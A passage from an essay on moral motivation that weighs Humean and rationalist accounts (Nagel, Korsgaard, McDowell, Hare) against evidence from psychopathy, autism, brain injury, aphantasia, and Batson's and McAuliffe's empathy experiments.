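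A consistent egoist can resist this argument. He might hold that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain, but that another person's pain does not in itself give them a reason to relieve it. He applies this to everyone, so he isn't claiming to be special. He can also believe that other people's pain is as real as his. If someone stands on his toe, he will shout only to give that person a reason to move, because he doesn't think his pain alone gives them one.

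Nagel could answer that hardly anyone believes that they alone have a reason to stop their own pain. People in agony think that the pain is bad and ought to stop, not merely that they themselves have a reason to stop it. That seems true of most people, and it makes the argument effective against someone who resents being hurt but is indifferent to hurting others. But it won't convince an egoist who has given up that resentment. His outlook is strange and unattractive, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

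The comparison with prudence is also less secure than Nagel needed. A Humean can say that the man moving to Rome starts learning Italian because he has a standing desire for his life to go well, which is so common that nobody mentions it. If he had no such desire, telling him that next year will be as real as this one might have no effect on him.

### Korsgaard on two kinds of doubt

Hume argued that morality can't come from reason because reason alone moves nobody. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues that this has the order of argument backwards. She distinguishes content scepticism, which doubts whether reason tells people what to do or want at all, from motivational scepticism, which doubts whether reason can move them. She holds that every argument for motivational scepticism takes content scepticism for granted.

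Michael Smith describes a case that Humeans accept, in which a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. His beliefs may all be true, and he may be very good at drawing conclusions from them. He is still irrational, because he doesn't want to do what he knows would get him what he wants. So at least one requirement of reason applies to desires as well as beliefs, and rational people are moved in accordance with it.

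Korsgaard asks what would rule out further requirements of this sort. One might be that anyone who sees that another person needs something, and that she could provide it, should want to provide it. If reason does require this, then seeing the need will move a rational person, as seeing the Picasso moves a rational collector. The requirement could still hold even if some people see the need and remain unmoved, because, according to Korsgaard, rage, grief, distraction, depression and illness can stop people from responding to reasons, just as they can stop people from drawing an obvious conclusion. A Humean who denies that such a requirement exists on the grounds that belief can't produce a desire is assuming what he set out to prove.

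Michael Smith accepts the point about the Picasso but rejects the conclusion that beliefs can be motives. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, will come to believe that the match is off. Her first two beliefs explain the third, but they aren't her motives for holding it. Similarly, if recognising a need makes a rational person want to help, the recognition explains her desire, but the desire is her motive for helping. Smith insists that this distinction isn't merely verbal. But Korsgaard still gets most of what she wants from his account, because recognition would produce a desire that wasn't there before.

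Humeans have a better reply, which is that the two cases differ. The collector's wish to buy the painting comes from his wish to own a Picasso, as Korsgaard allows. The woman's wish to help would not come from any earlier wish, so the collector's case is no evidence that a wish can arise in this way. A Humean can therefore accept Korsgaard's order of argument and become a content sceptic, asking what shows that reason requires anyone to help. Kant tries to show this with his argument against a policy of never helping, and Nagel offers another argument. Korsgaard shows that people can't dismiss those arguments just by saying that reason is powerless, but she doesn't show here that either of them works.

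Rationalists could also be right even if helpers always had an earlier desire. Michael Smith describes a "desire-rationalist", who thinks that all fully rational people want everyone's desires to be satisfied. On this view, the woman works out that a donation would satisfy the child's desire for water, and so comes to want to donate as a means to something she already wanted. The desire-rationalist and the Humean agree about how she came to act, but disagree about whether someone without the earlier desire would be less than fully rational.

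### McDowell: seeing what the situation requires

Nagel and Korsgaard look for principles that any rational person must accept. John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that anyone can reduce morality to principles, and starts from the way a good person sees a particular situation. A kind person notices when kindness is called for, and McDowell compares this sensitivity to perception. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, to act on what she noticed, her act would not be kindness. McDowell concludes that her view of the situation completely explains why she acts.

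McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. A Humean will explain this by her belief that the friend needs comforting and her concern for friends. McDowell is prepared to accept this explanation but thinks it is incomplete, because the same belief and concern might lead someone to comfort a friend when she ought to be doing something else. The virtuous person sees the friend's trouble, of all the facts in front of her, as the one that matters here. In McDowell's term, the friend's trouble "silences" the party, which is not merely outweighed but no longer counts for her as a reason at all, though on another evening it would have been a good reason to go out.

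McDowell acknowledges that people sometimes seem to see exactly what a virtuous person sees but act differently. Following Aristotle, he says that another desire has clouded their view. Someone who goes to the party while thinking guiltily about her friend appreciates the friend's trouble to some extent, but not as a virtuous person would. Even someone who stays away from the party after a struggle falls short, because she still gives weight to its attractions.

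Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, replies that desire produces just this way of seeing. He compares a hungry person looking at ripe strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian who has broken a leg. The hungry person attends to the strawberries and how to get them, and the kind person to the pedestrian and how to call an ambulance. Both get impatient at delays, such as a slow queue or a phone that is slow to start. Seeing the fruit strengthens the hunger, and hearing the pedestrian moan strengthens the wish to help. Someone who has just eaten may ignore the strawberries, and a callous person may ignore the pedestrian or think about robbing him. Since everyone needs desire to explain hunger, he argues that it is simpler to explain kindness the same way.

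McDowell holds that the virtuous person's whole conception of how to live explains her choice, and that no ordinary desire could. On his view, nobody can write this conception down as a set of rules, or understand it without coming to see situations as she does. Sinhababu points out that nobody can write down rules for what makes food delicious either, because people's tastes are many and complicated. Moral desires could be impossible to write down as rules for the same reason.

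He has more difficulty explaining silencing. He suggests that people stop weighing something once they know they won't act to get it, so a brave person who knows he won't run away stops considering his safety. But if he knows this because he wants to protect others much more than he wants to be safe, then the first desire has already outweighed the second, and McDowell would call that self-control, not virtue. A Humean may reasonably wonder whether the difference is as important as McDowell thinks, or whether many people are virtuous in his sense. Cadilha (2019) argues in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* that McDowell's account is unrealistic both philosophically and empirically.

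The larger problem is how to tell when someone's view is clouded. If the only sign is that she didn't act, then no case could show McDowell's claim that a clear view always leads to action to be wrong, and the claim doesn't explain why she didn't act. Sinhababu's comparison at least gives signs an observer could look for before she acts.

### Hare: representing another person's suffering

R. M. Hare tried to show that knowledge can motivate through imagination. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he claimed that nobody can fully represent another person's suffering without acquiring a preference about it. On his view, if the woman really knows what the child's thirst is like, she now prefers not to be thirsty like that were she in the child's position, with the child's wants, and her preference is as strong as the child's own.

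Hare starts from the claim that to suffer is partly to want the suffering to stop, so the woman doesn't know what the child's thirst is like unless she grasps how much the child wants water. She must then think of the person in that position as herself. Hare held that to think of someone as oneself is to take that person's wants as one's own. If the woman said she knew exactly how the thirst felt but didn't mind at all whether she would ever be in that state, he would conclude that she hadn't really imagined herself in it.

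Hare's principle is very plausible for severe pain but less plausible for wants in general. A woman who imagines becoming addicted to heroin may understand how badly she would want the drug and still prefer now that nobody give it to her. Hare could say that she has both preferences and that the wish to stay off heroin is stronger. Perhaps she does, but the example doesn't show it, and the only reason to think so is the principle itself.

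Someone who imagines a child's thirst but leaves out the child's wish for water has left out part of what thirst is. But representing a wish is not the same as having it, just as representing a belief is not the same as sharing it. Hare gets from representing the wish to having it by adding an assumption about what it means to think of someone as "me", which a person can reject without being wrong about how anybody feels.

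Even if Hare is right, the woman has acquired a preference only about an imaginary case. She wants to have water if she is ever in the child's position. She can want this and not care whether the child has any. A torturer may know how much his victim is suffering, and be sure he would hate to change places, without wanting to stop.

Hare used moral language to get back to the actual case. In a simple example of his, a driver wants to move someone's bicycle so that he can park, and the cyclist would prefer him to leave it alone. Once the driver has imagined being the cyclist, he has a preference for each position. These don't conflict, because one is about what happens when he is the driver and the other about what happens when he is the cyclist. They compete only when he asks what *ought* to happen. Hare thought that an answer to this question has to apply to every case of the same kind,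 whoever occupies which position. The driver then has to choose one answer for both, and he will choose according to which preference is stronger. (Zeno Vendler suggested a different way out, on which imagining oneself as the cyclist is imagining the very same situation from another point of view, so the two preferences were about the same case all along.)

The driver must therefore want to answer the moral question and be prepared to act on the answer. Hare accepted that someone could consistently refuse to make moral judgements. He argued that this would usually be imprudent, since people who think morally tend to do better in life. It may be good advice to think morally, but someone who does so in order to do better in life is acting in his own interest, whereas moral concern means acting for someone else's sake.

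A Humean can also accept much of what Hare says. If vividly imagining thirst produces an aversion to it, the process resembles sympathy as Hume described it, in which a lively idea of a feeling turns into the feeling. For the Humean, this would be a fact about how human minds work, and a creature that represented thirst accurately but felt nothing would not have made a mistake.

### The amoralist

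Suppose the woman's brother reads the same article. He understands the facts, can describe in detail what a day without clean water is like, and agrees that people who can help ought to. He isn't depressed or angry, he reasons well, and he saves for his retirement. But he doesn't care what happens to the child. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist.

Motivational internalists will say that the brother doesn't mean what he says, and that by "ought" he means only what other people call an obligation. Nagel would say that he doesn't fully accept that the child is as real as he is, and McDowell that he doesn't see the situation as a virtuous person does. Korsgaard would look for something interfering with his rationality. But as Michael Smith notes, someone might be unable to connect a reason with a desire without suffering from any of the interferences she lists. Pigden thinks that the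 brother may just be callous, which is deplorable but isn't a fault in his reasoning.

The Humean description has the advantage of relying only on what is already in the story. To improve on it, a rationalist has to find a fault in the brother that shows up in something other than his not caring. Nagel's charge would be more convincing if the brother were also surprised when other people got angry with him, or kept forgetting that they had plans of their own. Neither happens in the story, and a clever manipulator usually expects people's anger and keeps their plans in mind.

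The example of the amoralist still doesn't establish the Humean theory. It shows at most that recognising a need doesn't move everyone, and recognising one might still move his sister. A Humean will ask what distinguishes the two, if not a desire that she has and he lacks. They could differ in how they respond to what they recognise. Two people may believe the same evidence, but only one of them may draw the conclusion. The one who does has the capacity to infer. She doesn't need an extra belief that she should draw the conclusion, because she would then need yet another belief that she should act on that one. Similarly, the sister may have a capacity to form a wish to help when she recognises a need, and this capacity need not itself be a wish.

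If Humeans call that capacity a desire, they are using "desire" for anything that makes a person responsive to needs, and their opponents never denied that she has something of that sort.

### What evidence could settle it

We can't settle the question by observing that the woman wants to help when she helps, because Humeans, Nagel and Kant (as Walschots describes him) all expect to find a desire whenever anyone acts. Humeans disagree with the other two about what happened before she acted.

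People's ordinary explanations of their actions don't help much either. The man with his heel on the gouty toe will say that he moved because he was hurting someone. Nagel can take this at face value, but the philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that people leave out the desire because it is too obvious to mention. Michael Smith concludes that ordinary talk is too unsystematic to commit anyone to either account.

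In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu claims that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if the reasoning starts from a desire. The clearest evidence against this disputed claim would be a person who had no desire that could explain her wish to help, but who came to want to help after recognising by reasoning that someone needed it.

To look for someone with no prior desire to help, researchers would have to identify her desires beforehand. Sinhababu's comparison with hunger suggests some signs of an existing desire. If she already wanted distant children to be safe, news about them should have held her attention, good news should have pleased her, and a vivid report should have affected her more than a dull one. Pigden adds that someone who wants a result is disposed to pursue it by whatever means she thinks will work, and to remove obstacles. So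 if she already wanted the children to be safe, she should have taken other opportunities to protect them.

The Humean theory would gain support if the people who came to want to help after following an argument had always shown signs of such a desire before. If people who had shown no such signs regularly acquired a lasting wish to help, and tried other means when the first one failed, that would be evidence for Nagel. The argument would have to be dry enough not to arouse sympathy by itself, because the Humean theory allows feelings to produce new desires. A photograph of a child in need, for example, could make someone want to help by making her feel something, without giving her a premise.

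A Humean could always suggest that an earlier desire had gone unnoticed. The woman may have wanted to be consistent, or to be the sort of person who does the right thing, and no test can rule out every desire of this kind. But each suggested desire can be tested individually. If she donated because she wanted to think of herself as consistent, she should be less inclined to donate when she has an easier way to keep that opinion of herself. A Humean who proposed another hidden desire each time such a prediction failed would no longer be reporting an empirical finding about people.

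Results like these would show how people come to want to help, but not whether the brother is irrational. The desire-rationalist and the Humean could agree on every observation about him and still disagree about whether he is irrational. Evidence can help indirectly, by showing whether people who don't care about others also reason badly about other things, including their own future. This is one reason philosophers are interested in clinical cases that some of them present as real examples of amoralists.

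## What people with reduced empathy or imagery show

The unmoved brother is hypothetical, but some real people seem to lack one of the things that Hume, Kant or Smith relied on. If moral concern requires feeling for others, people who lack that feeling should have no moral concern. A single person who lacked it and still acted for other people's sake would refute the claim. A callous person who lacks the feeling is weaker evidence for the claim, because something else may have caused both the callousness and the lack of feeling.

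Denham, in *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that moral motivation requires empathy. People might need to feel empathy each time they act for someone's good, or they might need it while growing up to become able to act that way. Denham rejects the first version because an exhausted nurse who no longer feels anything for her patients may still look after them to relieve their suffering. But she may have learned to care when she could still feel, so her case doesn't test the second version. Testing it requires people who have had little empathy since childhood, and philosophers have looked for them mainly among psychopaths and autistic people.

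### Moral and conventional rules

Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, in which an interviewer scores 20 items, including callousness, superficial charm and poor control of behaviour. Each item is worth up to two points, and 30 points is the usual threshold. In principle, someone could reach it through traits such as charm, lying and recklessness without scoring any points for callousness.

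In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains the task, which psychologists first used with children. Children as young as three say that pupils may talk in class if the teacher allows it, but may not pull each other's hair even if the teacher allows that. Blair put questions like these to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The psychopaths tended to say that both kinds of act were wrong even with permission, although Blair had expected them to treat both as wrong only when forbidden. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often in explaining their answers. Blair suspected that they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart and condemned everything to look reformed. He proposed that most children learn not to hurt people because other people's distress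 upsets them, and that psychopaths never learn this properly because distress hardly affects them.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used this result against rationalism. If moral judgement comes from reason, he argued, people with abnormal moral judgement should have a defect in their reasoning. The obvious candidate is an inability to take other people's perspectives, but psychopaths usually do well on tests of this ability. Autistic children often do badly on them, yet Blair found that they still distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. Nichols concluded that psychopaths lack an emotional response to suffering rather than an ability to reason.

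But reasoning involves more than perspective-taking. Many psychopaths are impulsive and irresponsible, and neglect their own interests as well as other people's. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett took this as a sign that they have trouble responding to reasons of any kind. Nagel would expect the same, since he thought prudence and altruism have the same structure. But a lack of feeling might also explain why psychopaths are imprudent. Denham reports Heidi Maibom's suggestion that psychopaths feel unusually little fear. Someone who is rarely afraid has little to stop him from taking risks, and may also find it hard to understand or share other people's fear.

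### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Blair's psychopaths scored badly because they treated conventional wrongs as moral ones too. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2012) reports a version of the task designed to prevent this, in which 109 prisoners had to choose between the two categories. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some of the narrower traits that make up psychopathy did. The sample was much larger than Blair's, and the result makes it hard to maintain that psychopaths in general can't recognise moral wrongs.

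Some other tests of moral judgement ask about sacrificing one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that is about to kill five people. Others ask which reasons matter most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants. People with higher psychopathy scores gave less typical answers, but the correlation was only 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower.

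Even this small correlation is hard to interpret as ignorance of right and wrong. In the sacrifice dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save five as the atypical answer, but many moral philosophers would give that answer. About nine in ten participants were also students or members of the public, and few of them can have been clinical psychopaths. The results for offenders did not differ significantly from those for other people, though there were too few samples to detect anything but a large difference. In a separate analysis of the considerations that people treat as relevant to morality, those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, which may reflect what they care about more than what they know.

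Cardinale and Marsh (2015) question whether psychopaths' moral judgement is nearly normal. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, they argue that people can answer the standard dilemmas by applying abstract principles, without responding to anyone's distress. When they tested judgements about causing emotional distress separately from judgements about physical harm, they found that psychopathy made a difference. Their participants came from the general public, so the finding needs confirmation in people with a diagnosis.

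Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged sacrifice dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *Rational, emotional, or both* reaches a similar conclusion from studies that ask people separately what would be right and what they would do.

If psychopaths do know right from wrong, Nichols can no longer assume that their moral judgement is abnormal. But a Humean can then describe them as people who judge correctly but have no desire to act on their judgements. Motivational internalists will say of psychopaths, as they do of the brother, that they are only reporting what other people call wrong, and the usual tests can't rule this out. Nichols asked students about a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most thought he really did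 understand that it was wrong. Their answers suggest that internalism isn't part of the ordinary concept of moral judgement, though the students could have been mistaken about the killer.

### Whether psychopaths can feel for others

Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, questioned whether psychopaths are unable to feel for others. They showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people video clips of emotional interactions between hands, such as one hand hurting another, and had them experience similar interactions themselves. When they simply watched the clips, the offenders showed less activity than the others in brain regions involved in experiencing such interactions themselves. When Meffert and colleagues told everyone to feel with the people in the clips, the gap became much smaller.

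Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar in 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored at least 30 on the Checklist. Participants saw pictures that included snakes, burn victims and people crying. When they just watched, the 15 high scorers showed a weaker response than the others in several brain regions involved in emotion. When they tried to strengthen whatever they felt, the difference in those regions disappeared, and the high scorers' response was about as strong as the others' had been when just watching.

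Brain activity doesn't reliably show what someone feels. For this reason, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation of Meffert's results somewhat speculative. Shane and Groat add that the offenders in such studies may have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without feeling more. They tried to avoid this problem by asking people to change their own emotions, but this means their experiment doesn't specifically test empathy.

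Telling psychopaths to imagine another person's pain doesn't always make their response normal. When 121 male prisoners saw pictures of injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, the 37 with the highest psychopathy scores had typical brain activity if they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but unusual activity if they imagined it happening to someone else. This matches Batson's distinction between the two kinds of imagining.

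If psychopaths can share people's feelings when asked, though, they would have at least part of what Kant requires on Vilhauer's reading, the ability to sympathise deliberately, but would not use it unprompted. Smith and Hazlitt would also need to explain why most people imagine another person's situation unprompted, if a psychopath can do so but only does when asked. If the answer is that most people already take an interest in others, some concern comes before the imagining.

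Nichols has suggested that concern for others doesn't depend on sharing their feelings. As Denham describes his proposal, a "concern mechanism" makes people want to help as soon as they recognise that someone is in distress. Toddlers help people in distress at between 12 and 18 months, but they can't work out what others believe until they are between 32 and 48 months old. Denham doubts that evolution would have produced a separate mechanism to do what shared feeling already does, and points out that children share feelings before they show concern. Neither point is decisive, and children could share feelings first without their later concern depending on it.

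Denham also reports a finding by the neuroscientist Jean Decety that supports Nichols. Psychopaths differed from other people in brain regions associated with concern, but not in those associated with sharing feelings. They may therefore share other people's distress normally and still not care about them, which would be a problem for Hume. But Decety's finding is hard to reconcile with Meffert's finding that psychopaths respond less when they just watch. In another study Denham cites, psychopathy scores among 90 male offenders were unrelated to compassion or perspective-taking, although the offenders as a group scored lower on both than 28 men who were not offenders. One reason the findings conflict may be that psychopathy has several dimensions. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), a meta-analysis, concludes that these are related to cognitive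 and affective empathy in different ways.

### Autism and conscientiousness

Kant's philanthropist goes on helping people out of duty after he has lost his sympathy. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett argued that some autistic people are real examples of people acting morally without empathy. They find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling, yet many are conscientious, sometimes scrupulously so. Kennett drew on personal accounts in which autistic people describe working out moral rules for themselves and keeping to them. Psychopaths treat people much worse, though they are usually better at reading them. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, as Kant thought, and doesn't require empathy.

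Victoria McGeer replied that this concern needs explaining too. Many autistic people have a strong need for order, which McGeer argued is an emotional source of their conscientiousness. Most people are also moved by attachment to particular people and by concern for their place in a group, but on McGeer's view autistic people may rely more on the need for order.

A Kantian can accept part of this, since Kant thought respect was a feeling. Both sides find it harder to say whether this sort of rule-keeping is moral concern. A man who returns a borrowed book on time because lateness makes him anxious isn't doing it for the lender. But if a need for order fully explained the rule-keeping, breaking any rule should seem equally serious. The autistic children Blair tested thought that hurting people was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it, so they seem to have recognised something about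 harm beyond the fact that a rule forbids it.

Denham reports that autistic people often respond to others' distress about as strongly as anyone else, as measured by facial expressions, bodily arousal and brain scans. This conflicts with Kennett's comparison, which assumes that they feel little for others. On Denham's description, autistic people feel for others but have trouble understanding them, and the reverse is true of psychopaths. Since autistic people are the ones who generally keep moral rules, the comparison now supports Hume better than Kant.

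*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compares brain scans of 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 healthy men. The offenders' brain regions for movement and bodily sensation responded less than the healthy men's to almost every emotional expression they saw or heard. The autistic men showed a similar reduction only for laughter and for faces expressing disgust. This suggests that autistic men catch emotions more readily than psychopaths do, though catching someone's emotion is not the same as being concerned for them.

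Findings about empathic concern itself conflict. In a *Clinical Psychology Review* article, Cusson, Meilleur, Bernhardt and Soulières (2025) reviewed over 40 studies and treated cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern separately. According to *The Empathy Deficit Isn’t Ours*, an advocacy blog post by Autism Answers Back, they found that the differences between autistic and other people depend heavily on which kind of empathy researchers measure and how. The post adds that autistic people report as much concern and shared feeling in themselves as other people do, and attributes many apparent deficits to tests that rely on language or on conventional ways of showing emotion.

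The post may overstate the case. In *Distinct empathy profiles in autism and social anxiety* (2025), the autistic group had lower empathic concern and perspective-taking than the control group, and reported more personal distress. They scored within the normal range on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, so even their difficulty understanding others appeared on one measure but not another.

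Kennett's examples therefore probably don't show that people can be conscientious without feeling. A group with somewhat lower average concern can still have plenty of it, and someone who finds other people's troubles very distressing is not indifferent to them. A particular autistic person might fit Kennett's description, but we would have to find out what that person feels rather than infer it from the diagnosis.

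### Patients with frontal lobe damage

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued against motivational internalism by discussing patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients had behaved normally until the injury. Afterwards they could still say what was right and reason well about moral problems on paper, but they often behaved irresponsibly in their own lives. Most people sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity, but these patients showed little such response. Roskies concluded that they sincerely judge actions to be right or wrong without being moved at all. Because they learned the meaning of moral words before they were injured, it is harder to argue that they never understood what "wrong" means than it is with psychopaths.

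Sweating is a sign of arousal, however, so the test is likely to miss what Hume called calm desires. The patients may also understand moral problems less well than their answers suggest, because people with this kind of damage have difficulty working out what others feel, though not what others think. Finally, an internalist can reasonably treat the injury as another exception, like depression, but internalism predicts less with each such exception.

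In *Feeling for others*, Maibom also draws on people with frontal lobe damage, but concludes that someone who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy can still be motivated not to harm others. Roskies's argument requires patients whose moral judgements don't motivate them. Both could be right if the patients refrain from harm for reasons unconnected with their moral judgements. Maibom lists several considerations that stop people from harming others, including fear of being harmed themselves and reluctance to add to a cycle of violence.

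A patient who refrains from hitting people because they might hit back is not showing moral concern. Reluctance to add to a cycle of violence is closer to moral concern, at least if he is thinking of the people who would suffer. But Maibom's claim is only about refraining from harm, which usually demands less of a person than helping. The woman with the newspaper, for example, can avoid harming the child by turning the page.

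Like Denham's nurse, patients injured as adults had years to learn from other people's feelings, and they may have kept the habits and values they acquired then. Their concern for others could show that concern can outlast empathy, but not that it could have developed without empathy.

### Aphantasia

People with aphantasia have little or no ability to form mental images at will. If people need to picture someone's situation to care, those with aphantasia should care less. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that they feel less sympathy for characters in stories and less fear when they read something frightening. It also reports that people with stronger imagery feel more empathy in response to descriptions, but not to pictures.

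If the woman in the flood case had aphantasia, the newspaper's text might move her less than it moves most readers, but a photograph would affect her as much as it would affect anyone else. This would fit Hume's account, since the photograph would supply some of the liveliness that her own imagery could not.

These results are about what people feel, partly towards fictional characters, and someone who feels less than others can be just as ready to help. They are also about picturing, whereas Smith and Hazlitt were mainly interested in considering how things are for someone, which a woman who can't picture the flooded street can still do.

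Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia describe their memories and the future scenes they imagine as less vivid and less rich. This suggests that they can still imagine future events, though less vividly. It doesn't show how well they can take another person's point of view. To test that, researchers would have to ask people with and without aphantasia to consider someone's situation from that person's point of view, check what they had understood, and then give them a chance to help.

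### What such cases can establish

A clinical case would refute the claim that moral concern requires feeling only if the person had no relevant feeling, so researchers would have to rule out empathic concern as well as affective empathy. Refuting the developmental version of the claim would also require that the feeling had been missing since childhood. The person would also have to help when nobody was watching and when helping required some sacrifice, since otherwise fear of blame might explain the behavior. No group discussed here clearly meets all these conditions.

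It is harder still to show that feeling *is* necessary. Psychopaths tend to be impulsive and relatively fearless as well as callous, so even if every one of them lacked moral concern, we wouldn't know which of these traits was responsible. Callousness and criminal behaviour also count towards the diagnosis, so a finding that psychopaths treat others badly partly reflects how they were selected.

Clinical evidence is better at showing that a person can have one ability without another. Many psychopaths understand other people's minds well but do little to help them, so perspective-taking alone isn't enough for concern. Hume, Kant and Hazlitt could all accept this, although Hazlitt would have to say that these psychopaths never form a clear enough idea of the good they could do. The finding is a stronger objection to the view that better information about other people's feelings alone would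 make everyone kind.

If one patient helped strangers while feeling nothing for them, that would show only that such help is possible. The woman with the newspaper might still need to feel something before she gave. To find out what usually moves people like her, psychologists have to change what ordinary people feel or imagine and see whether they help more.

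## Experiments on what makes people help

Psychologists can change what ordinary people feel or think by asking them to imagine something, telling them about a person in need, or having them read an argument. They can then check whether those people help more than others do. Many experiments only ask people how willing they would be to help, but someone could sincerely answer "very willing" and then not help. A few ask people to give money or time, or to take someone else's place in an unpleasant task.

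### Helping when it is easy to leave

Hazlitt argued that someone who only wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable could turn away from a beggar as easily as help him. Batson's best-known experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 1981, relies on the same idea. Forty-four women at the University of Kansas each watched a student called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks while she worked on a task. The women thought they were watching her live on closed-circuit television, but the video was a recording and Elaine was acting. After two of the ten rounds, she appeared clearly distressed and said that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

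Batson varied how easily the women could escape. Half had to watch only the first two rounds, so they could now leave, while the other half would have to watch all ten. He also gave each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. It made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the observer's own or very different, because Batson expected people to feel more concern for someone similar.

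A woman who wants to end her own distress may well take Elaine's place if she would otherwise have to watch eight more rounds. But if she can leave, leaving is an easier way to feel better. Leaving doesn't help a woman who wants Elaine's suffering to stop, because the shocks will continue. So if concern is really a wish to relieve one's own distress, easy escape should reduce helping in everyone. If it is a wish for Elaine's good, only the women who feel little concern should help less when escape is easy.

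Among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, 7 of 11 agreed to take her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 2 of 11 did when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 9 of 11 agreed in the first case and 10 of 11 in the second. Batson expected this pattern if concern is altruistic. The result is also better evidence about action than a rating of willingness, because the women believed they were agreeing to real shocks, though they never received any.

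Eleven people is a very small group, and similarity is a doubtful way to produce concern, since Batson's readers later felt least concern for Kayla when she was a student like themselves. In a second experiment, he therefore gave 48 women a placebo. Those told it would make them feel warm and tender could attribute any tenderness to the pill, and so would notice mainly their distress at Elaine's situation. Those told it would make them uneasy would notice mainly their concern. Among the women who could leave, 10 of the 12 who noticed mainly their concern took Elaine's place, compared with 4 of the 12 who noticed mainly their distress.

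A woman who feels for Elaine may expect to feel guilty or sad even after leaving the room, in which case only helping would end her discomfort. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1987 that concerned people help in order to cheer themselves up, and found that such people helped less if they believed a drug had temporarily stopped their mood from changing. Batson's group replied with experiments in which people expected something else to improve their mood, and those who felt concern still helped. Concerned people have also offered more help than others when they thought nobody would know whether they had helped, which counts against the idea that they only want to avoid looking bad. Each of these experiments tests one selfish motive, so an egoist can always suggest another, but Batson's hypothesis has survived several tests it could have failed.

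The design doesn't separate concern from duty, because a woman who thought she ought to take Elaine's place would also gain nothing by leaving. Nine of the eleven women who felt little for Elaine left when they could, which suggests that seeing her suffer was not enough to move most of them to help. A Kantian can reply that nobody has a duty to take electric shocks for a stranger, and Batson did not ask these women whether they thought they had one.

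### Do instructions to imagine make people care more?

In most later experiments of this kind, psychologists produced high or low empathy by giving people instructions before they read or heard about someone in need. Batson usually told the high-empathy group to "imagine how the person being interviewed feels" and the low-empathy group to stay objective and detached. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane point out that if the high-empathy group reports more concern, imagining may have raised concern or staying objective may have lowered it. To find out which, researchers need a third group that receives no instructions.

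McAuliffe had included a group without instructions in an earlier online experiment, published in 2018. It had 657 participants, many more than Batson's experiments, and he registered his plans in advance. People without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on a seven-point scale, and those who tried to stay objective rated it at 5.07, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Imagining how the other person felt raised concern by less than a fifth of a standard deviation compared with no instructions, which was not a clear increase. Imagining oneself in that person's position made almost no difference. People who felt more concern also offered better support to the person in distress, which is closer to action than a rating. But this was a correlation, and they may simply be better at comforting others.

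McAuliffe and colleagues then combined 177 results from 85 papers. Instructions to stay objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations compared with no instructions (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.55). Instructions to imagine the other person's feelings raised it by 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17), which is compatible with no effect. The difference between the two groups therefore comes mainly from lower concern among people told to stay objective.

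Most researchers had compared only the two groups with instructions. Across 107 such comparisons the gap was larger, at 0.68, but more of the results were statistically significant than experiments of that size should produce, which suggests that some experiments with weaker results were never published. Corrected estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, depending on the method. The comparisons with an uninstructed group were much more consistent, and based on them, a medium-sized gap is the most plausible estimate.

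This weakens Batson's evidence that imagining how someone feels produces concern, because much of that evidence came from comparisons with people who were trying to stay detached. It doesn't undermine the logic of his escape experiments, which require only that two groups differ in concern, regardless of which group's concern the instructions changed.

Smith could explain the result by saying that people imagine a sufferer's situation without being asked. In one set of experiments that McAuliffe and colleagues describe, people who responded naturally to someone in need reported the same thoughts and feelings about her as people who deliberately took her perspective. On this view, the instruction to stay objective lowers concern by stopping people from imagining her situation as they normally would. But the instruction also tells people to be detached, so it may suppress concern directly,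 or just make people reluctant to admit to it.

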